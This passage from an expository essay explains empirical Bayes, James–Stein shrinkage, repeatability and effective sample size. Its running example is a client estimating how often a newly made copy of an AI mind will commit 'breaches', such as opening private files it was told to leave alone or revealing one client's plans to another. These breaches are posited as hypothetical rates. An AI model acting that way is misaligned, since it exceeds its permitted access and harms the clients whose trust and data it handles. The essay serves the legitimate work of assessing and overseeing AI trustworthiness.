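The evidence about κ comes from how the breaches are distributed among the copies, since the lineage's total of 40 breaches in 2,000 jobs is compatible with any value of κ. If all forty siblings had a breach rate of exactly 2%, about 15 of them would get through 50 jobs without a breach. With κ = 100, about 18 would. With κ = 10, about 28 would, and a few bad copies would account for most of the breaches.

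Suppose 18 siblings had no breaches, 12 had one, four had two, four had three and two had four. The variance of these counts is 1.44. Luck alone would give a variance of 50 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.98. If dispositions also differ, the expected variance is

0.98 × (1 + 49/(κ + 1))

Setting this equal to 1.44 gives κ of about 104, so the forty-first copy's estimate is 2.7%. The client has used the siblings' records twice, first to find the lineage's average and then to find how well that average predicts any one member's record.

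Choosing κ by hand is riskier, because a prior with too much weight can decide the verdict before anyone looks at the results. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) gives a simulated example. Two AI models have identical scores on two large tests, but model B gets 115 of 200 questions right on a small third test and model A gets 100. A standard method finds no clear difference in their average scores, while a Beta prior worth about 4,000 questions leads to the correct conclusion that B is better. However, the prior already favoured B, with a mean of 52.5% for B and 50% for A. If both models had the same 50% prior, the estimated gap in their averages would fall from 1.3 percentage points to 0.1.

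A client who cannot estimate κ well should at least show how the answer changes with κ. Fairall and Glinnan recommend this for their own model, in which a single number sets the strength of pooling. For the forty-first copy, this means reporting the whole table instead of one row.

### Robbins and Stein

Estimating the prior from the group's own data is called *empirical Bayes*, a term the American statistician Herbert Robbins introduced in 1956. Robbins found that for some kinds of data it isn't even necessary to assume a shape for the prior. Breaches are rare, so the number a copy commits in 50 jobs approximately follows a Poisson distribution. A copy that averages λ breaches per 50 jobs then commits *x* of them with probability

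p(x | λ) = e^(−λ) λˣ / x!

It follows that λ × p(*x* | λ) = (*x* + 1) × p(*x* + 1 | λ). Averaging both sides over the unknown distribution of λ gives Robbins's formula:

expected breaches in the next 50 jobs = (x + 1) × (share of copies with x + 1 breaches) / (share with x)

For the 18 siblings with a clean record, Robbins's formula predicts 1 × 12/18 = 0.67 breaches in their next 50 jobs. The Beta model with κ = 104 gives almost the same estimate, 0.68. But Robbins's formula gives 0.67 again for siblings with one breach, then jumps to 3 for those with two, because it relies on groups of only four copies. The Beta model gives more plausible estimates of 1.0 and 1.3. Robbins's formula would work well for a lineage of many thousands, but with forty copies it is worth assuming a shape for the prior.

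Charles Stein reached shrinkage from a different direction. In 1955 he showed that when someone estimates three or more averages at once, using each sample average for its own true mean is not the best policy. He assumed that the samples are independent and normal, and he judged the estimates by their total squared error. In 1961, he and Willard James published a simple rule that does better. In units where each sample average has a variance of 1, the *James–Stein estimator* for *k* averages is

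estimateᵢ = μ₀ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (yᵢ − μ₀), where S = Σ(yᵢ − μ₀)²

The statistician can choose any guess μ₀ in advance. The raw averages have an expected total squared error of *k*. The James–Stein estimates have a smaller expected error whatever the true means are, and it falls to 2 if every true mean equals μ₀.

This result became known as *Stein's paradox* because it holds even when the quantities are unrelated. The two-level model helps explain the rule. If the true means vary around μ₀ with variance τ², the correct weight on μ₀ is 1/(1 + τ²), and (*k* − 2)/*S* is an unbiased estimate of that weight. When the raw averages lie far from μ₀, *S* is large and the rule hardly moves them. Combining unrelated quantities therefore usually improves the estimates very little.

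A client should not rely on Stein's guarantee alone. Copies usually have records of different lengths, and Morris and Lysy show that the guarantee can then require shrinking long records more than short ones, which is the wrong way round. One rule that keeps the guarantee for all 31 hospitals moves the estimate for the hospital with 67 patients only 8% of the way to the average, but moves the estimate for the one with 1,340 patients all the way. This happens because the rule has to limit total error for every possible set of true means, including sets in which the small hospitals really are extreme.

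Morris and Lysy restore sensible weights by treating the hospitals as exchangeable. They remark that the same judgment would rule out using butterfly populations and sports-car sales to improve hospital estimates.

### Eighteen baseball players

Fourteen years after James and Stein's paper, few people were using their estimator. Efron and Morris set out to show that it worked in practice in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975). They used the batting averages of 18 major-league baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. A batting average is the share of official at-bats in which the player gets a hit, so .300 means 30%.

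Efron and Morris wanted records long enough for the normal distribution to be a fair approximation, but short enough to leave most of the season for checking the predictions. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because they expected an extreme player to be hard for the method. Clemente had 45 at-bats by 26 April. The James–Stein rule requires equal variances, so for the other 17 players they took everyone the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on 26 April or 3 May.

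They first transformed the averages so that each had a variance of about 1, then shrank them towards the mean of all 18. The weights, estimated from the data, were 79.1% for the group mean and 20.9% for the player's own average. In the client's terms, κ was about 170, so the group's record counted as much as about 170 of a player's own at-bats.

On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01, less than a third as much, for the shrunken estimates. The shrunken estimates were closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players. For example, Thurman Munson started the season at .178, shrinkage raised his estimate to .244, and he batted .316 from then on.

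This was a small study, and Efron and Morris say they chose examples in which they expected the method to do well. But Munson's case shows that it worked because the differences among players after only 45 at-bats each came mostly from luck. The best and worst starts were therefore poor guides to the rest of the season. The forty-first copy has even less of a record, and breaches are much rarer than hits.

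### When few copies have a record

Empirical Bayes estimates τ² and then treats the estimate as known. This may be acceptable with forty siblings, but it can cause serious errors with four.

Suppose the client has records for only four siblings, with 50 jobs each, and they committed 0, 1, 1 and 2 breaches. The lineage's rate is again 2%, but the variance of the counts is 0.67, less than the 0.98 that luck alone would produce on average. The best-fitting τ² would be negative, which is impossible, so the client sets it to zero. The prior weight κ then becomes infinite, and the forty-first copy gets an estimate of exactly 2%, whatever its own record.

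Small groups often produce an estimate of zero for τ² even when its true value is positive. In the normal case, if the true τ² equals σ²/*n*, the correct weight on the lineage is one half, but a client with four copies would still estimate τ² as zero 32% of the time. With forty copies, this would happen 0.4% of the time. Morris and Lysy point out that when τ² is estimated as zero, the usual formula also gives each member's estimate a margin of error of zero, which implies complete certainty from very little evidence.

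*Full Bayes* avoids this by giving τ² its own prior and averaging over its possible values. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the client takes the lineage's rate as 2% and initially thinks κ is equally likely to be 10, 100 or 1,000. The four siblings' records change these probabilities from one third each to 3.7%, 38.5% and 57.8%. The records make it more likely that the copies are similar, but do not rule out large differences.

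For the copy with one breach in ten jobs, averaging over the three values gives an estimate of 2.4%, close to the 2% from empirical Bayes. If the copy had instead committed four breaches in ten jobs, a client who had fixed τ² at zero would still estimate 2%. Under full Bayes, four breaches are strong evidence that copies can differ a lot, so the probability of κ = 10 rises to 60% and the estimate rises to 14%.

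Morris and Lysy's full-Bayes method treats all positive values of τ² as equally likely beforehand. They tested it on groups of 4, 10 and 20 members with equally long records. Intervals meant to contain a member's true value 95% of the time did so at least 94.5% of the time, however much the members' true values differed. For ten of the New York hospitals with similar caseloads, James–Stein shrinkage reduced the best hospital's score from 2.05 to 0.64. The full-Bayes method reduced it only to 0.88, because it allows for uncertainty about τ².

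Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used full Bayes on AI test results for the same reason, since sparse data can make variance estimates unstable. They analysed 30,859 test runs from 22 benchmarks. In each run, a language model operated through a *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and turns its output into actions. Their statistical model estimates how much of the variation in success comes from language models, scaffolds, tasks and the interactions between them.

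Hardy and colleagues calculated the reliability of each ranking, which is the variance of the true differences divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. This ratio equals 1 − B, the weight that an individual's own record deserves. Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 when they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 when they ranked the models alone. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the models' reliability by at most about 0.10, because most of the benchmarks they examined for this included only two or three scaffolds.

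Clients of a copied mind face the same limit. If all forty siblings ran in one scaffold, their record could be an excellent guide to another copy in that scaffold but a poor one if the copy runs in a different scaffold. More jobs in the first scaffold would not do much to improve predictions about the second.

### The exceptional copy

The main objection to shrinkage is that it can misjudge an exceptional member even when it lowers the group's total error. Clemente started the season batting .400, and the James–Stein rule reduced this to an estimate of .290. He batted .346 for the rest of the season, so shrinkage replaced an overestimate of 54 points with an underestimate of 56. This made his estimate only slightly worse, but the increase in error can be much larger. Efron and Morris calculate that in a group of 18, shrinkage can raise one member's expected squared error to up to 4.6 times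 what it would otherwise be. The possible increase is greater in larger groups.

The client is hiring only one copy and gains nothing from better estimates of the other forty. Morris and Lysy similarly question whether the hospitals' administrators would accept a less accurate estimate for one hospital in exchange for a more accurate estimate for another.

To see how exceptional a copy would have to be, the client can compare the two estimates at each possible true rate θ. *Bayesian-Agent* (2026) makes this comparison for the success rates of AI agents. The raw rate has no bias, and its expected squared error is θ(1 − θ)/*n*. The shrunken estimate varies less but has a bias towards the group, so its expected squared error is

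[n θ(1 − θ) + κ²(θ − m)²] / (κ + n)²

With *m* = 2%, κ = 100 and ten jobs, the shrunken estimate has a smaller error than the copy's own record for any true rate between about 0.3% and 14%. Outside that range, the copy's own record is better. A copy that breaches trust in 5% or even 10% of its jobs is much worse than its siblings, but ten jobs are so few that shrinkage still gives the better estimate. The objection applies to a copy whose rate is above about 14%, and it matters because such a copy could do the most harm.

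If the client really regards the copies as exchangeable, shrinkage lowers the expected error for this copy too, given what the client knows, because this copy is as likely as any other to be one of those it helps. This is a good reply to the complaint that only the group benefits, but it fails when the client has specific reasons to think the copy is unusual. Efron and Morris had such reasons in Clemente's case, because he had hit exceptionally well in other years. The James–Stein rule did not use that information. A better model would have included it as a covariate and shrunk Clemente towards the average for players with similar histories.

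In discussing estimates of school quality, *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) also notes that shrinkage is safest when the true outliers have records at least as precise as everyone else's. Lineages could easily fail to meet this condition. If clients stop hiring a copy after its first few breaches, the worst copies will have the shortest records, and the formula will pull them hardest towards the average.

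Efron and Morris's remedy was to limit how far shrinkage could move any one estimate. In one version, no estimate could be more than 0.68 standard deviations from the player's raw average. This reduced the largest possible error for an individual from 4.6 times the unshrunken level to 1.5 times, and kept 80% of the expected reduction in total error. It put Clemente at .351, very close to his later average of .346. But it made Munson's estimate worse, because his terrible start really had been bad luck. His estimate was .218 with the limit and .244 under full shrinkage, and he later hit .316.

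The limit would also affect the forty-first copy. With the same transformation and the same maximum of 0.68 standard deviations, its estimate could not fall below 4.5%, compared with 2.7% for κ = 100. The 4.5% figure is rough, since the normal approximation is poor for ten jobs. A cautious client might still prefer it, because underestimating a breach rate will often do more harm than overestimating it.

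However, the limit protects every copy with an unusual record, whether the cause is a fault or luck. Changing the prior may be better. Under Beta(2, 98), a breach rate of 50% is practically impossible, so a copy with five breaches in ten jobs gets an estimate of only 6.4%. Suppose instead that the client assigns a 1% probability to the copy having a fault that could have given it any breach rate, and keeps Beta(2, 98) for the other 99%. The estimate for a copy with one breach in ten jobs then rises only from 2.7% to 2.8%, but the estimate for a copy with five breaches rises from 6.4% to 49%, because the client is now almost certain that it is faulty.

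## Why near-identical copies justify heavy pooling

The client could estimate κ from the forty siblings because they already had records. If the owner made the copies this morning, there are no separate records to compare, and the client has to judge the between-copy variance τ² from what copying does. The argument that τ² should be tiny has three premises:

- a mind's conduct depends on its state and its situation
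- copying reproduces the state
- the copies face situations drawn from the same range

A mind's *state* here means everything in it that affects what it does, including its weights, instructions and memories. Let *p*(*s*, *x*) be the probability that a mind in state *s* commits a breach in a job of type *x*, and let *w*(*x*) be the share of its jobs that are of that type. Its disposition is then an average over the types of job:

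θ = Σ *w*(*x*) × *p*(*s*, *x*)

Two copies with the same *s* and the same *w* must have the same θ, so if all the copies share both, τ² is zero and κ is infinite. Heavy pooling also makes sense when the copies are only nearly identical. If their breach rates have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, κ is about 19,600, and one breach in ten jobs raises the forty-first copy's estimate only from 2% to 2.004%.

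### Different acts from the same disposition

One objection is that copies often behave differently even when they get the same job. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software normally picks one at random, so even the same copy might not do the same thing twice. It may therefore seem odd to treat one copy's conduct as evidence about another.

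The argument for pooling requires only that a mind's state and situation fix the probability of what it does, not the act itself. Suppose two copies both have a breach rate of exactly 2%. After 50 jobs each, they will have different numbers of breaches 69% of the time, although neither is more trustworthy than the other. Chance differences like this make each copy's own record a poor guide to its rate, which is a reason to pool. Pooling becomes less useful only if the copies' rates differ.

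*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment that shows how little a difference in acts can mean. The company asked one model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman", with the software set to take the most probable token every time, and still got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

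The answers differed because of how busy the server was. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers, which slightly changes the totals because of rounding. When the engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 answers were the same. The eight instances that wrote "New York City" did so because they had run alongside different requests from other users, not because they had a lasting preference for that phrase.

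Agents that use tools also vary between runs, sometimes in ways that matter. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times under identical conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order in which a model used its tools and 0.69 for the details it entered, such as search terms and dates. Fewer than 5% of the final messages matched exactly. Where the order of tools was most consistent, 90% of runs were correct, compared with 61% where it was least consistent.

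A client can learn from these figures how much luck there is in a single job, but not whether any instance had a tendency of its own. To find that out, someone would have to follow the same instance through many jobs.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of consistency that helps to show the distinction. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². A model that always passes half its tasks and always fails the other half has a consistency of 1, while a model with an even chance on every task has a consistency of 0. Yet every fresh instance of either model has a long-run success rate of 50%.

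*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compares a model's judgments about the meaning of sentences with those of human participants. It concludes that repeated runs of a model vary around one fixed judgment, whereas people interpret the sentences differently from one another. Sampling a model a hundred times is therefore more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people.

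### Incomplete copying

The premise that copying reproduces the state can fail if the owner leaves something out, which is easy to do with a working agent. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which an AI agent runs an online wholesale shop. The researchers wanted to fork an agent partway through, but found that its activity logs and working files were not enough to restore its exact state.

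Making the copies required saving the model's files, the state of the market, the exact sequence of messages the model could see, and the point it had reached in using its tools. Before sending its first request to the model, each new copy checked the saved data against digests, which are short codes that change if the data changes. An owner who does the same can give the client good evidence that nothing was lost in copying.

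Even an exact copy of a model may behave differently on another machine. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of the chips can significantly change a model's responses, because small rounding differences early in a chain of reasoning grow into different conclusions. If one copy always runs on unusual hardware, the effect could last, which would make it a real difference in disposition.

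Hardware rounding noise probably has little effect on most breaches. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such noise has a negligible effect on token probabilities close to 0 or 1, but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. A copy with a 2% breach rate may have a 2% chance of a breach in every job, or a 50% chance in one job out of 25 and almost none in the rest. Rounding matters more in the second case, because the copy sometimes faces a choice that could easily go either way. But there is no obvious reason for rounding to favour breaches over clean jobs, so its effects should mostly cancel over many jobs.

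Leaving out memories or instructions is likely to matter much more. If copies share only weights, the client should not assume τ² is close to zero for conduct that depends on what each copy has been told.

### Different roles

The premise about situations fails whenever the owner gives copies different work. In the earlier breakdown of the siblings' record, the breach rate was 0.5% in 1,600 routine jobs and 8% in 400 jobs with private files. Suppose eight siblings did all the jobs with private files and the other thirty-two did only routine ones. The forty siblings' breach rates would then have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the client would calculate a κ of only about 21, even if all forty were in the same state.

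The remedy is to pool the rates separately for each type of job, *p*(*s*, *x*), and then weight them by how much of each type the new copy will do. A copy that will split its time equally between the two kinds of work should have an expected breach rate of 4.25%. As with the supervisor, this fails if no sibling has done the new kind of work. It can also fail if the role comes with new instructions, since these change the state as well as the situation.

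The siblings' records test all three premises together. If all forty still had the same disposition, luck would spread 40 breaches among them as unevenly as in the example only about 4% of the time, so some of them have probably had different work or changed since the fork. But this evidence is not overwhelming, so a client who has checked the files and knows that the siblings did similar jobs soon after the fork could reasonably use a κ well above the 104 estimated from the counts.

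### Repeatability

Biologists who study animal personality measure the same balance between lasting differences and passing ones. They call it *repeatability*, the share of all the variation in a behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals:

R = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

σ² is the variance between observations of the same individual. R is 0 when all the variation is within individuals and 1 when all of it is between them.

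Since κ is σ²/τ², it equals (1 − R)/R. Putting this into the shrinkage weight *n*/(*n* + κ) gives the weight for an individual's own average after *n* observations:

weight on own record = *n*R / (1 + (*n* − 1)R)

If R is 0.65, one observation gets a weight of 65%, and eleven together get about 95%. In the example, κ is 104, so R is 1/105, slightly less than 0.01.

Statisticians call the ratio R an *intraclass correlation*, and its meaning depends on what the groups are. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) groups an agent's results by task. A high value there means that the agent's success depends mostly on which task it gets, but does not measure whether copies differ. For the client's purpose, the groups must be copies, with several observations of each.

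### Clonal fish

Individuals built from the same blueprint may still have noticeably different minds. The Amazon molly, a small, all-female freshwater fish, is well suited to testing this. A mother's offspring are genetic copies of her and of one another, and they need no parental care, so researchers can separate them at birth.

In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022) put newborn mollies from eight mothers into identical tanks with the same light, temperature and food. A camera above each tank took a photo every three seconds for 11 hours a day. They analysed the 26 fish with complete records for all 70 days, using about 924,000 photos per fish.

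The fish already differed on their first day. Repeatability was 0.65 for hourly swimming speed (95% credible interval 0.48 to 0.80) and 0.80 for distance from the tank walls. Neither body size nor their mother's identity explained the differences in speed.

The fish's predicted speeds then spread further apart over the ten weeks, so repeatability rose. Fish that were fast in the first week still tended to be fast in the tenth. Laskowski and colleagues suggest that feedback may be responsible, for example if a more active fish finds more food and becomes more active still. They could not rule out small differences in what the fish experienced between birth and being moved to the tanks.

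With a repeatability of 0.65, someone predicting a fish's speed should give its eleven hourly readings a weight of 95% and the average of its clones only 5%. These weights apply only to its speed on that day, because consecutive readings may partly reflect something temporary, such as how much the fish had eaten. Repeatability for the first week as a whole was lower, at 0.57, but the shared genome was still a poor substitute for observing the fish.

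Clones also differed in other experiments, but the size of the differences varied. *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf, 2017) reports four swimming tests on each of 94 seven-week-old mollies. About 30% of the variation was between individuals, whether the fish had grown up alone or had spent their first one or four weeks in a group. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* (Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2023) followed 34 mollies for 280 days and found that this share, known as repeatability, differed between traits.

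| Trait | One observation | R | κ | Weight on own record after ten observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed on day one (Laskowski and colleagues) | one hour | 0.65 | 0.5 | 95% |
| Distance swum (Bierbach and colleagues) | one test | about 0.30 | 2.3 | 81% |
| Activity (Scherer and colleagues) | one day | 0.37 | 1.7 | 86% |
| Time spent feeding (Scherer and colleagues) | one day | 0.18 | 4.5 | 69% |
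| Number of offspring (Scherer and colleagues) | one brood | 0.18 | 4.6 | 68% |
| Breaches in the running example | one job | 0.01 | 104 | 9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because an hour of swimming contains far more information than a single job with a yes/no outcome. Rare breaches would give a low R even if the copies differed considerably. For a lineage with an average breach rate of 2% and a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points between copies, R would be only 0.09.

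### Mothers, predators and different traits

In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) tracked 107 mollies from 13 mothers for their first 28 days. They divided each brood between two sets of tanks. The water in one set also flowed through a tank holding a predatory fish, which the researchers fed a molly twice a week, so the young fish could smell both the predator and its prey.

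The fish that smelled the predator swam more slowly and spent more time near their refuge. The threat changed the average, *m*, but the variance between individuals was about the same as in the other group. If a change in working conditions affects a whole lineage in this way, the client needs a new estimate of the lineage's breach rate but can keep the old estimate of how much the copies differ.

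The mother accounted for 65.9% of all the variation in swimming speed, and the individual fish for only 5.9%. For use of the refuge, the mother accounted for 2.1% and the individual for 26.7%. About 92% of the lasting differences in speed were therefore between families, compared with 7% of those in refuge use. An observer who knew how a newborn's sisters behaved could predict its speed well, but would learn little about its use of the refuge.

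Surprisingly, the mothers' behaviour did not predict their offspring's in either case. Something about a mother, perhaps the hormones or nutrients in her eggs, affected all her daughters' speed without making them swim like her. Sisters were therefore a better guide to a daughter's speed than her mother was, even though they all had the same genome.

Gallagher and colleagues also found a much lower repeatability for speed than the 2022 experiment did. Repeatability stayed below 0.2 until after the third week, whereas the earlier fish had values above 0.4 throughout the first month. They think this is probably because their larger number of fish and mothers let them separate differences between families from differences between individuals. Laskowski and colleagues had looked for an effect of mothers and found none, but eight mothers and 26 fish may have been too few to detect it. The 0.65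 could therefore partly reflect which mother a fish had.

A lineage of copied minds can contain smaller groups of closer relatives. If an owner edits one copy and then makes twenty more from it, those twenty are like sisters from one mother. The client should pool their records with one another before pooling them with the rest of the lineage.

### Why a saved state contains more than a genome

The fish are evidence against heavy pooling for individuals that share only a genome. A genome helps direct the growth of a brain but does not specify every detail, so two clones start life with different brains. Laskowski and colleagues list several things that could make clones differ at birth, including chemical marks that change how genes work, resources from the mother and random events during development.

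The saved state of a digital mind records the result of its development, so every full copy shares whatever effects chance had on the ancestor. The closest AI equivalent of clonal fish is a set of models trained with the same recipe but different *random seeds*, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four small models of this kind. Their overall internal structure was very similar, but they differed in details that the researchers did not fully investigate. A copy of any one of the four would have the same details as its original.

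A finding that clones differ on their first day does not imply that full copies differ at the fork. How the clones' differences grow afterwards is more relevant, because full copies can also start to diverge once they have different experiences.

### How much instances of one AI model differ

Recent tests of AI agents fit the prediction that fresh instances have nearly the same disposition, though few researchers have tested it directly. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a set of tasks that require interpreting images and using tools, includes three complete runs for each of two models, with a fresh agent every time. The standard deviation of the success rate across runs was 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 points for Kimi 2.6.

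Chance could explain all of this variation. The published percentages imply about 265 tasks. If one task in six were a coin toss and the others were certain, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points. Some of the variation may also have come from the language model that graded the results, because regrading identical runs changed the scores by almost as much.

Even if the whole 1.21 points were a real difference between instances, κ would be over 1,600 at a success rate of around 40%. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but κ would still be around 180 if the true figure were three times as large. These runs measured competence, so a client worried about breaches would need a similar test that counts them.

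Longer tasks leave more room for luck to accumulate. Pan and colleagues had each of 15 models run the simulated shop ten times, always starting in the same market. Differences between models accounted for 64.8% of the variation in final wealth, and differences between runs of the same model for 35.2%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average, but in one run it finished with less money than it started with. Anyone who judged that instance only by its own result would have concluded that it was a poor trader, even though it began in the same state as the other nine.

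The closest AI equivalent of the fish experiments is Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They had a model reason about a case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease or whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf. For each case they collected five separate pieces of reasoning, then had the model continue from each one several times, giving a probability each time. An instance here is the model together with one piece of reasoning, so they had repeated observations of each instance.

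The intraclass correlation was typically about 0.5, meaning that about half of the variation in answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the instances had already produced. With a correlation of 0.5, five answers from one instance deserve a weight of 83% in predicting its next answer about the same case. Answers from a different instance still usually had some predictive value, which Smolin and Wilder take as a sign that instances with the same model weights tend to have similar beliefs.

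These differences appeared only after the instances had begun to reason separately, so they are weaker evidence against heavy pooling than they may seem. Two full copies made after the reasoning would share it. The effect may also be brief, since an instance that has come to suspect one player will reason afresh about the next. If its errors on different cases are unrelated, they will average out, and its long-run tendency will be close to that of the others. Smolin and Wilder did not test whether an instance leans the same way from case to case, which is what a client would most want to know.

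Comparing the wording of answers is a poor substitute for comparing behavior. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that a model's answers to the same open-ended request usually score above 0.8 for similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) finds that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas also score above 0.8, partly because answers to the same request tend to resemble one another. The original paper's pairs did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness may be real. But two copies could describe their respect for privacy in almost the same words and still differ in how often they open private files.

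### One prior weight for each trait

A lineage's κ depends on the trait being judged. Among the fish, family predicted speed well but refuge use poorly, and Gallagher and colleagues warn against generalising from one trait to another. *Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) reports similar unevenness among ten AI models that rated words on 14 qualities. Models' own ways of rating particular words accounted for 4.8% of the variation in ratings of how pleasant a word is, but 34.0% in ratings of how strongly it suggests a gender. These were different models rather than copies of one, so the figures show only that minds can be very alike in one respect and much less alike in another.

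For copies, the likely size of κ depends on which part of their state most affects the conduct being judged. Suppose the copies share weights and instructions, but each keeps its own notes about its clients. Whether a copy opens files it was told to leave alone may depend mainly on its training and instructions, so a κ of 1,000 could be reasonable. Whether it reveals one client's plans to another also depends on its notes, so a κ of 10 might be better.

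If the lineage's rate were 2% for each kind of breach, the forty-first copy's estimated rate would be 2.1% if its one breach was opening a private file, but 6% if it was revealing a client's plans. The client should therefore count the two kinds of breach separately and estimate κ for each.

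## Repeated evidence and shared faults

When copies are similar enough to justify a large κ, their records can also repeat one another. If 1,000 identical copies receive the same unusual request and all refuse it, the client has learned a lot about how they handle that request, but very little about how they would handle others.

### Effective sample size

*Correlation*, written ρ, measures how closely two outcomes go together. It is 0 for independent outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always match. Suppose *n* outcomes each have variance *v*, and every pair has correlation ρ. To get the variance of their average, add *n* variances of *v* and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρ*v*, then divide by *n*²:

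variance of the average = (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

An average of *m* independent outcomes has variance *v*/*m*. The *effective sample size* is the value of *m* that makes the two variances equal:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Survey researchers have used this correction since Leslie Kish's work in the 1960s, because people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. They call 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ the *design effect*.

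If 1,000 copies face the same situation and their outcomes have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they provide as much evidence as 1,000/500.5, or about two, independent trials. A million copies would also provide about as much evidence as two trials, since the effective sample size can never exceed 1/ρ.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic for instances of one AI model. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) asked seven models to judge whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. Each model judged each item ten times. On the set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation between judgments of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Asking more times would hardly have helped, because the correlation came from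 the item, which was the same each time.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families label 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their labels with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong about 51 of the pairs, while independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong about fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges.

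The formula works best when all pairs have similar correlations. Kohli checked the result with a second method that does not assume this and got almost the same answer. Correlations may vary more in a lineage with several branches, and a client should then look at those within and between branches separately.

### Shared dispositions and shared situations

The client has already used a version of this formula to estimate κ, by comparing the variance of the siblings' breach counts, 1.44, with the 0.98 that luck alone would produce. The ratio, 1.47, is a design effect. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) uses the same comparison for five models that vote on whether a piece of software is relevant to cryptography. The variance of the votes was 1.17, against 0.38 for independent models, so the five were worth about 1.6 independent models.

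The siblings' jobs have an intraclass correlation of less than 0.01 when grouped by copy. The 2,000 jobs therefore provide about as much information about the lineage's average rate as 1,360 independent jobs would, which is still plenty. Zhang and Martinez found much higher correlations because they grouped judgments by item. The same model's jobs can therefore be almost uncorrelated when grouped by copy but very highly correlated when grouped by situation.

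These two kinds of grouping correspond to two reasons why copies' outcomes may be correlated. The first, which justifies pooling their records, is that the copies share a disposition the client does not yet know. This correlation disappears once the client knows the shared breach rate. The second is that the copies faced the same situation. This correlation remains even if the client knows their disposition perfectly, so the records provide less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes would.

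Suppose all copies have exactly the same disposition, and that 4% of situations give any copy an even chance of a breach while the rest give none. The long-run breach rate is 2%. Two copies in the same situation have outcomes with a correlation of 0.0096/0.0196, or 0.49, where the top number is the variance of the breach rate between situations and the bottom one is the variance of a single outcome. The value of 2,000 jobs for estimating the long-run rate then depends on how the owner assigned them:

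| Assignment of the 2,000 jobs | Effective number of jobs |
|---|---|
| 2,000 different situations | 2,000 |
| 50 situations, each faced by all forty siblings | about 100 |
| One situation, faced by 2,000 copies | about 2 |

In the middle row, 40 breaches in 2,000 jobs would provide about as much evidence as two breaches in 100 independent jobs. Starting from a Beta(1, 1) prior, the client's estimate of the breach rate would have a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.32 if all 2,000 jobs were independent. Adding more copies would barely reduce it, because even an unlimited number of copies in the same 50 situations would provide only as much evidence as 102 independent jobs. To reduce it much further, the owner would have to try new situations.

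However, the client may want to know about one of those 50 situations in particular. If half of the forty siblings committed a breach in it, the forty-first copy probably has about an even chance of doing so too. For that question, the forty outcomes are forty separate trials. A client should therefore decide what to predict before counting the observations.

Copies can also share mistakes that have little to do with how hard a situation is. If Kohli's nine judges had erred independently, their majority vote should have been right about 94% of the time, but it was right only 72% of the time. Kohli measured each item's difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed about it. Difficulty explained just 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with a finer measure.

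In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and 21 judges provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent ones. Someone who wants models to vote on a question of fact should therefore choose unrelated ones. But the client predicting one copy's conduct needs evidence from its relatives, because they are likely to share its faults.

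### Counting the ancestor once

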